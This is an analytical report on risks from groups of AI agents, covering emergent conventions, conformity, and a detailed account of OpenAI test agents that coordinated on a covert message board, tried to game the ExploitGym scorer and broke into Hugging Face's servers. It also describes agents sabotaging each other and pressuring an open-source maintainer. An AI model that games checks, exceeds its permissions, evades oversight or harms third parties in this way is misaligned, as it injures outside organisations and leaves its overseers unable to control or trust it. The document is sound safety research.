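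In a version with only two letters, Q and M, groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M, even though an agent with an empty memory chose it 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. The preference came from how agents responded to mixed experience. After two failures, an agent switched to M about 85% of the time if its latest partner had chosen M, but switched to Q only about 45% of the time if that partner had chosen Q. By the third turn, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, so they met M more often, which strengthened the tendency.

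The follow-up by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models responded to every possible memory and used the results to simulate groups of many sizes. Interaction could create a preference where the agents had none, or amplify or reverse one they already had. For example, individual Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups also became more predictable as they grew, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

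These simulations closely matched runs with the real models, so the bias can be explained by the behaviour of individual agents. A tester who tried each agent with every possible history could calculate it in advance. Testers miss it when they examine only agents with an empty memory. Checking every history is possible with two words and a short memory, but not for an agent that has spent a week reading messages.

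Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged. They suspect the models recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its well-known outcome. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified the task as a coordination game, recommended repeating any choice that had succeeded and predicted rapid agreement.

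Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked misidentified the game as one played with a single partner. Sticking with the first success works for a pair, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. They also point out that some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned a letter everyone had agreed on and moved to another, which reciting a known result would not explain. This is a good reply about the choice of letter. The general habit of copying whatever works may well come from training, but that makes no difference to someone who has to deal with the resulting group.

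A convention is at most a modest goal. A group that has agreed on M will usually return to M after a small disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. Saying that the group "wants" M predicts this correctly, but it is no more necessary than ascribing desires to the marble. Flint and colleagues predict the behaviour of large groups with an equation that contains no goals, so List's argument gives no reason to ascribe one. The mechanism matters more when the convention has consequences. If coding agents settled on skipping a slow safety check, the group would keep skipping it, and new agents would probably learn to do the same.

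### Following the majority

Agents may also copy one another when there is no reward for doing so. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one agent saw how many of the others held each opinion and then stated its own. The agents had no memory and heard no arguments. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion nearly always fitted the formula

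P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to +1 if everyone holds the first. The number h is the agent's own leaning towards the first opinion, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside magnetic field.

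If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group would choose the first opinion 69% of the time. If 95% of the group held the second opinion, the agent would choose the first only about 6% of the time. A group that began with that majority would therefore keep it for a very long time, even though every member leaned toward the first opinion. With h at 0.3, agents in an evenly divided group would choose the first opinion 77% of the time, which is a strong enough leaning to overturn the majority. For this value of β, the leaning needed to do so is about 74%.

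Groups of real models could get stuck on the opinion they were inclined against, but only for some pairs of opinions. This was possible on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. It did not happen on energy, for example, where Gemma groups came to favour renewables however large the starting majority for fossil fuels. De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side they were inclined against. It correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed there from those on which they switched sides.

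The researchers call a stuck group "misaligned" when it holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose from an even start, whether or not that opinion is harmful. They also warn that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group permanently. In their most detailed example, however, they added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones, making the stubborn agents 41% of the combined group. The opinion persisted after the stubborn agents left, even though no agent remembered them.

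A tally of opinions is also much simpler than the information that working agents exchange. The same tendency may have appeared in a real incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Anderson reports that one of OpenAI's test agents reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that rewarding subagents during training for working under an orchestrator played an important role in making the agents defer to one another. Conformity may not explain how the behaviour began, though. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the others' message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

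### Keeping one another running

Some aims make sense only for members of a group. Suppose one agent writes code and another tests it. If somebody shuts down the tester, the writer can't finish its task, so it has a reason to keep the tester running. The tester has a similar reason to protect the writer, because without new code it has nothing to test. The pair could therefore resist being shut down even if neither agent cares about its own survival, and looking for a survival instinct in each agent separately would miss this.

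The same reasoning applies to whatever else the group depends on, such as a shared file or a means of communication. OpenAI's test agents rebuilt their message board after the company, apparently without knowing what it was, cleared the original. The board was useless to an agent working alone.

However, agents protect one another only while they need one another. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to translate one program, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies disabled each other's accounts and killed each other's processes. Their incompatible tasks gave each a reason to remove the other two, and running on the same model did not prevent this.

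In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents ended this conflict by holding a contest for which language gave the fastest program. The losers accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them. A procedure that the agents had invented overrode the goals of most members, much as in Pettit's groups. But the winning goal still came from one agent's user, and in Anthropic's example that agent had looked for a measure that seemed neutral but would probably favour its own language.

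### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

These mechanisms could lead a group towards a trivial aim as easily as a dangerous one. Anderson argues that dangerous aims have an advantage, and that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen about indirect takeover risk from swarms of agents, and has three parts, which Anderson calls formation, drift and selection.

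Formation concerns which agents start a group. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and permissions than it has, so it is more likely to look for help. Suppose 1% of agents have ambitious goals and half of these try to recruit others, while only 1% of the remaining agents do. About a third of the recruiters would then have ambitious goals, compared with 1% of all agents, although most recruiters would still want something modest.

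OpenAI's agents fit half of this account. They seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck, but they were stuck on a test and wanted only the answers. Anderson expects this to change as agents improve, because the ones that still get stuck will be those attempting the most. That is plausible if people keep assigning the same kinds of task. But if they assign harder tasks to better agents, as they have so far, many agents with modest goals will still get stuck. Recruitment can also fail, as it did when the three translating agents treated one another as obstacles.

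Drift happens inside a group that already exists. Agents may occasionally pick up new goals, and an agent whose new goal is ambitious has more reason to spread it, since it needs the others' help. Over time such goals should become more common. Anderson describes this part of the argument as more speculative, and the main evidence is against it. The group at OpenAI kept to its original, unambitious aim. Anderson also cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied the spread of misaligned ideas between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce.

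The experiments on conformity also suggest that a new goal would have trouble spreading. It begins with one agent, and even if that agent wants to persuade the others, agents that follow the majority will tend to ignore it or talk it out of the goal. A determined minority can still win if it is large enough. In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that overturning an established convention sometimes took only 2% of the group and sometimes 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the majority already preferred. An ambitious goal would presumably spread easily in some groups and hardly at all in others.

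If developers shut down the groups they notice, selection will favor the groups that are hardest to notice or that re-form most readily. The rebuilt message board illustrates this, although OpenAI had cleared the original without detecting it, and one case is weak evidence of a trend. Anderson also infers that persistent groups will be more ambitious, which is the weakest step in the argument. A group can persist with a trivial aim, as the groups in the naming game did when they kept to one letter of the alphabet. Ambition may even be a disadvantage under surveillance, because a group that acquires computing power and recruits widely is easier to notice than one that shares test answers.

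Anderson also considers selection across generations of models. Later models might learn to form such groups more readily, because accounts of incidents will end up in training data and some OpenAI models encountered the group while still in training. He doesn't expect the effect to be large. If it does occur, rogue groups would become more common, but models that learned from this incident would be learning from agents whose goal was to pass a test.

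## What happened when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face?

The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

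Most of what we know comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the security breaches from April to July. The other report, by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examines what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts).

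This was far too much to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The message counts don't depend much on its judgment, but the figure of 700 attackers and most of the findings about motives do.

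### The first message board

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file that was missing from its task. It guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a note on an internal service that agents used to install software. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own. The file was missing because OpenAI had forgotten to upload it, as its researchers explained in a talk covered by SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026).

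Over the following weeks, agents used this board to share information, including ways to reach the internet. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new research model that could also read the board, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on this model.

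On 4 July the agents used the software service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service, and rebuilt it on 6 July, which erased the board. Some OpenAI staff had already seen agents leaving messages in late May and again in late June. But the leaders who dealt with the outage did not understand that the agents had been communicating on a large scale or why it mattered.

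### The second board and the attack

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. The next day a few agents began leaving messages again, by a different method. That evening another agent independently started a separate board to gather ideas, because it had concluded that its task was impossible. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

The figures usually quoted for the incident refer to this later board, between 8 and 13 July. METR identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and estimates that its classification missed a few thousand more, which brings the total to more than 70,000. The raw data contains 1.2 million entries, but most are fragments of files that agents split up to post.

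Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without solving it. They were reluctant to rely on this because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not. The agents could have scored full marks on the first night, and nothing they did afterwards, including the attack, could have improved their scores.

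The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist. Hugging Face hosted records of other models' attempts at a related test, and the agents hoped that these or other private data would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data.

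Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together). According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

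Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. That day, agents running on a different unreleased model, which had been through different training, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in shared storage. The new agents used these to regain administrator access to the software service.

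Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had stolen. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because of the attack, so the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

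### How the agents organised themselves

In most messages on the board, agents were helping one another. METR classified about 19,000 messages as questions or requests and 37,000 as replies, information or ideas, but fewer than 4,000 as coordination. Agents offered to review one another's work, and some set up personal mailboxes. Two agents appear to have invented the mailbox independently, and others copied it only after the second attempt.

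The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, it met a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which let the new agent work longer before it had to stop. PHASEONE10841 gave the new agent a file of its findings, and the new agent took over as the main organiser.

This successor sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work from the successor, either directly or through other agents. Other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that had first run commands there and a few others assigned agents to different parts of the work.

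The agents also developed rules to avoid interfering with one another. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to block a proposal. One agent wanted to replace a shared file that belonged to a teammate who had gone silent. It announced a countdown, heard no objection and went ahead. The teammate thanked it on returning. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Some agents ignored requests to pause.

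The group could learn things that no single agent could. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could never find out how the scorer handled its submission. But it could arrange to send evidence, as it finished, to agents that were still running. Doing this did not benefit the agent and might make it fail its own task.

The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers for such experiments, mostly among agents with little budget left. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the flag for their task and believed this disqualified them. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget. Others urged it on, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed these experiments cancelled its own because it decided the risk to its task was too high.

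METR judges that a single agent, even with a very long run, would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones. This is plausible for the experiments on the scorer, which required some agents to continue after others had finished. It is harder to assess for the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody gave a single agent the same target and a comparable amount of compute.

By 13 July the agents were worried about impostors. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. Some agents began to sign their messages digitally. Each published a key that anyone could use to check its signatures, and kept the key that produced them secret. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages that day.

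A signature of this kind shows that two messages came from the holder of the same secret key, but not who the holder is or whether anyone should obey it. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Did the group have a goal of its own?

OpenAI had told each agent to use one particular vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used another method. Nobody asked the agents to fool the scorer, but an observer who assumed that the group wanted to fool it could have predicted much of the group's behaviour. For example, the group kept working after it had the flags, and the founder's successor lost interest in Hugging Face when agents found no link between the company's servers and the test. By Dennett's standard, being able to predict the group's behaviour this way is a good reason to ascribe the goal to it.

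The case also partly meets List's stricter conditions, because the board served as the group's shared memory. For example, the founder's file let its successor continue the project where the founder had left off.

However, each agent's own interests may explain most of this, as they do when workers strike. METR had its AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. An agent could have several motives. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

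| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents wanted something that could help with their own task. The group's goal was therefore largely one its members shared, like the high prices the AI sellers agreed on. It was emergent in that no principal had assigned it, but an investigator could have found it in the chain of thought of almost any agent on the board. This explanation fits the volunteers less well, especially those that still had a large budget.

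### Why did so many agents join in?

One explanation is that these agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they came across the board, and simply found others there doing the same. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

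METR reports that of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined the attack. This doesn't show what a typical agent would have done, because the agents on the board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, and most of them had come to cheat.

Evidence also suggests that an agent could move toward such an attack without a group to encourage it. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used someone else's exposed credential to search Hugging Face. But that is much less serious than taking over a company's servers, and a habit of cheating does not explain why agents risked their own tasks for strangers.

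A more worrying explanation is that the group made its members behave worse. The agent that continued because its peers were doing it had just recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task. Another agent, described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), had decided that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead when a peer posted GO with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

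Anderson also thinks that the group made its members' behaviour worse, but says the strength of the effect is unclear because agents that were already misbehaving may have used the group as an excuse. Participation in the attack climbed from about 20% to over 90% after an agent confirmed that it could obtain private data from Hugging Face. The agents may have joined because others had, or because the attack now looked likely to work. Separating these explanations would require telling agents about the discovery without telling them how many others were using it, which neither investigation did.

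The agents could also restrain one another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first obeyed. A few agents read about the attack and refused to take part. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some agents that were troubled by what they saw raised it on the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

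OpenAI attributes the behavior to its training of subagents, which exchange messages with their orchestrator through an official tool. A model rewarded for following such messages could learn to act on messages from other agents without learning to check who sent them or whether the sender has any authority. An assignment on an unofficial board would then look much like one from an orchestrator.

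OpenAI supports this with a review of its training records. In rare cases, agents without the official tool had found their own ways to collaborate, and training had rewarded them for it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during one of the research model's training runs, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. The model had also trained while the first board existed, so it may have learned to use that kind of board as well as to cooperate in general.

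This explains the agents' helpfulness better than the other explanations. It fits less well with the table of motives, in which only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. However, an agent that defers out of habit might not mention it. The evidence also comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The scope that METR and Redwood Research had agreed with the company did not include how the behaviour arose in training. Commentators criticised the limits on the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

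The three explanations are compatible. The tendency to cheat explains which agents came to the board, and training probably explains why they cooperated so readily there. Encouragement from other agents clearly affected some individuals, but its effect is the hardest to measure because there was no comparison group of agents that wanted to cheat but had no board.

### A similar case with Mythos 5

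An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, suggests that OpenAI's training isn't the whole explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, along with accounts for them to reuse, and later agents found and used what it had left. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

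This case closely resembles OpenAI's first board, since in both one agent left something in a shared place and others picked it up. But the collaboration here was far smaller, and most of the unauthorised actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so it is better evidence about individual persistence than about groups. Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way. He argues that if such training explains both incidents, that would be less worrying than if agents had learned to recruit one another as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks.

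### What the test conditions limit

Both incidents happened in tests that made misbehaviour more likely. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. Its monitors of agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests, but it has since extended them to such tests. Some agents could work for days, and the longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to end up on the board. The AI Security Institute had also disabled safety filters and allowed agents to access the internet. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

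These conditions make it impossible to estimate how often ordinary agents would do the same. The behaviour is still relevant outside hacking tests, because the first board started because of a missing file, and people who use agents at work often forget to attach files.

OpenAI later tested how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure it was not told to attack. With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, there would have been about seven instead of 700. Seven agents would probably have struggled to do as much damage, but just one agent started the main board and just one found the credentials.

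## Do agents that behave well alone behave well together?

Agents that behave well alone don't always behave well together. If four cars reach a junction at once and each gives way to the car on its right, none of them ever crosses. Safe members therefore don't guarantee a safe group, which is the weak form of the claim that safety is non-compositional. One example is enough to prove this, so no experiment could overturn it.

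The stronger claim is that real AI agents fail in this way so often that tests of single agents are a poor guide to how groups behave. Anderson argues that safety properties often don't carry over from agents to groups, and that many current methods of testing, monitoring and aligning agents won't simply extend to groups. Evidence could refute the stronger claim by showing that groups behave no worse than single copies of the same models across many tasks, or that researchers can predict a group's behaviour from its members' test scores. Developers could then keep testing agents one at a time. Groups might even be safer than their members, for example because agents catch one another's mistakes.

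### Agents that accept an off switch

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of corrigible agents can be incorrigible.

The analysis starts from a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised for one agent and a human. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or stop the action. The human knows how valuable the action is, but the agent can only estimate it. If the human always decided correctly, waiting would never do harm, because the human would approve every good action and stop every bad one. But a human who sometimes makes mistakes might block a good action, so an agent that is confident enough that its action is good will prefer to act at once.

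Suppose the agent's estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent is willing to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where β measures how erratic the human is, starting from 0 for one who never errs. Above this range the agent acts, and below it the agent switches itself off. If σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5.

In the paper's main example, two agents each control one of a firm's advertising campaigns, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects the firm to gain 0.48 if only its own campaign runs and lose 0.48 if only the other's does. Since 0.48 is within the limit, each agent would wait for the manager's decision if the other campaign were not an option. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the result is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the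 second. The table shows what each agent expects from every combination of choices, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting, so it acts. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Neither can now do better by changing only its own choice. Both have bypassed the manager, although each would have done better, by its own estimate, if both had waited.

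An agent that waits lets the manager choose to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The budget split also matters because, once agent 2 has acted, agent 1's decision only determines how much its own campaign adds to the result. Agent 1 expects to add 0.384, a little less than before, but the variance of that estimate is 0.32 instead of 1. Because it is much less uncertain, it has much less reason to ask the manager, and the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.16. By the same arithmetic, both agents acting is an equilibrium whenever each expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other's to lose the same amount, so the example doesn't depend on 0.48 being so close to 0.5.

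Corrigibility does carry over to the group if the group's value is just the sum of the agents' contributions. The other campaign then contributes the same amount whatever an agent chooses, so it cancels out when the agent compares its options. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but small departures from a plain sum can break corrigibility. If running both campaigns added a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would in effect be deciding about a campaign worth 0.55, which is over the limit. The researchers found failures with several other ways of combining the two values and call such failures the norm.

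In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used an example in which trust matters more. Two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one system acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system will therefore do whatever it expects the other to do, so a credible promise to wait would solve the problem. Such a promise wouldn't help in the advertising example, where agent 1 prefers to act even when it is sure that agent 2 will wait.

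The model is simplified, in that the agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and never learn from what the others do. Its definition of incorrigibility also covers an agent that would rather switch itself off than wait, which poses little danger. And a language model may accept correction because its developers trained it to, without taking into account how often humans make mistakes. The theorem shows that a group's corrigibility needs a separate check, but it does not show how often real groups would fail that check.

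### Organisations of agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared groups of AI agents with single agents running the same model, on twelve tasks that set business goals against ethics. In ten of the tasks, the group was a consultancy whose agents had roles such as research director and web-search intern, emailed one another and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these ten tasks on cases that US regulators had brought against companies. For example, the task of proposing how a regional bank could increase its profits and market share is based on Countrywide Financial's settlement over discriminatory lending.

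The single agent received the same list of roles and had to imagine the consultancy's discussion before writing its proposal. This was a sensible control, because otherwise any difference might have come from the role descriptions alone. Another model then graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more tasks, and refusals counted as ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know whether a single agent or an organisation had written each proposal also rated the single agents' proposals as more ethical, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists,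 and their scores correlated only moderately with the model's.

Transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, mostly did their work without raising any. Second, the other agents ignored those that objected and stopped emailing them, so the project continued even when an agent refused to take part. If that agent had been working alone, its refusal would have stopped the project.

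The remaining two tasks were in software. In one, agents built a system to recommend news articles, where fake articles tended to attract more views. Single agents mostly added safeguards, such as filtering out headlines in capital letters, while teams mostly added none. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the reviewer approved it even though the reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm. In the other task, agents decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The teams found most of the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases.

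In these tasks, getting better results means acting less ethically, so the teams may have scored worse on ethics partly because they were better at the job. A company that uses a team for its better results would still have this problem.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table gives the ethics gap between single agents and organisations on a scale from 0 to 1.

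| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

A better model, Opus 4.5, nearly removed the gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy and the hospital, which is evidence against the strongest reading of non-compositionality. But on news recommendation it made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the teams remained just as far behind.

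The organisation's structure made less difference than the model. The researchers sampled 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies and flat groups, and found that structure had only small effects. Simple review steps did not close the gap. The researchers found no general gap with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, but those results are hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even on its own and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. All of these models are now at least a year old.

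### Failing at the same time

Suppose 100 agents each fail 1% of the time. On average one fails, whether or not the failures are related, but the chance of a disaster depends almost entirely on whether they are related.

| How the agents fail | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that at least ten fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 63% | 1 in 13 million |
| One failure in ten comes from a cause that affects all of them | 60% | 1 in 1,000 |
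| All together | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Even the modest shared cause in the second row makes it about 13,000 times as likely that ten or more agents fail. Someone who tested one agent at a time would measure a 1% failure rate in all three cases and couldn't tell them apart.

Agents that run on the same model often share causes of failure because they tend to make the same choices. In one example from Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches of code the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they could write about anything. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build impressive things, more than half wrote either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by calculating the paths of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even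 though they could have warned one another.

Unlike identical titles, identical demands on a shared resource can do harm. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Those with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,000 requests per job. Similarity may not be the only reason, since any agent competing for scarce slots has an incentive to ask more often. A more varied group might also have flooded the system with requests.

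Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. But it expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

Anderson thinks correlated failure should change which kinds of misalignment people worry about. Many accounts of catastrophic risk involve an AI that secretly pursues the same goal everywhere. A model that misbehaves only in certain circumstances can also be dangerous, though it seems less so. If thousands of copies meet those circumstances at once, perhaps in a shared source such as a company's main code repository, they may all misbehave together without having planned it. Evidence that a model has no hidden long-term goal would not rule this out. Anderson accepts that such failures are less risky than deliberate coordination by scheming agents, but thinks AI companies underestimate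 them.

### Contradictory instructions

Similar agents can also come into conflict. Anthropic ran an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different language. The program ran on a fourth machine that all three copies could control. Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

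Every model quickly concluded that the others were deliberately obstructing it. The agents disabled accounts, killed processes, and disguised some of their own code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was still going at the end.

Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, agents apologised, cleaned up the harmful code they had written and asked for a human to step in.

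These endings suggest that newer models are better at resolving conflicts, but they don't show what the agents did beforehand. In some runs, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 first locked the other agents out, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic counts these runs as truces. That is reasonable when the damage can be undone, but a truce would come too late if an agent had already deleted the only copy of a rival's data.

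Anthropic says that the strongest models were not strictly better at resolving conflicts, because a model that carries out plans more effectively can also use force more quickly. It suspects that resolving a conflict depends on other abilities. An agent has to consider what the others are trying to do, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do, and recognise when to stop and ask a person.

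Each of the three tasks was harmless. An agent working alone would presumably have finished its translation without sabotaging anyone, so an ordinary test of the task would not have revealed the problem. People made the underlying mistake by giving the agents incompatible instructions, but large organisations often make that kind of mistake.

### Good behaviour among other models

Agents may also behave differently when the others run on different models. *Emergence World* (2026), a paper from the startup Emergence AI, describes five simulated towns that ran for 15 days. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed models. According to the company's summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, each town had ten agents with the same set of roles, such as engineer and conflict mediator. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

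According to the business technology site Verdict, the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 created a democracy with no recorded violence. Those running on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 crimes, and all ten were dead within four days. The Gemini 3 Flash agents wrote an elaborate constitution but also set 111 fires and got into 507 physical conflicts. The GPT-5-mini agents never established a working society. In the mixed town, the Claude agents committed theft and intimidation, which they had not done among themselves.

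*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reported the results under a headline that called Claude the safest. The results from the mixed town make that ranking less useful, because they suggest that an agent's behavior among copies of itself may not predict its behavior among different agents.

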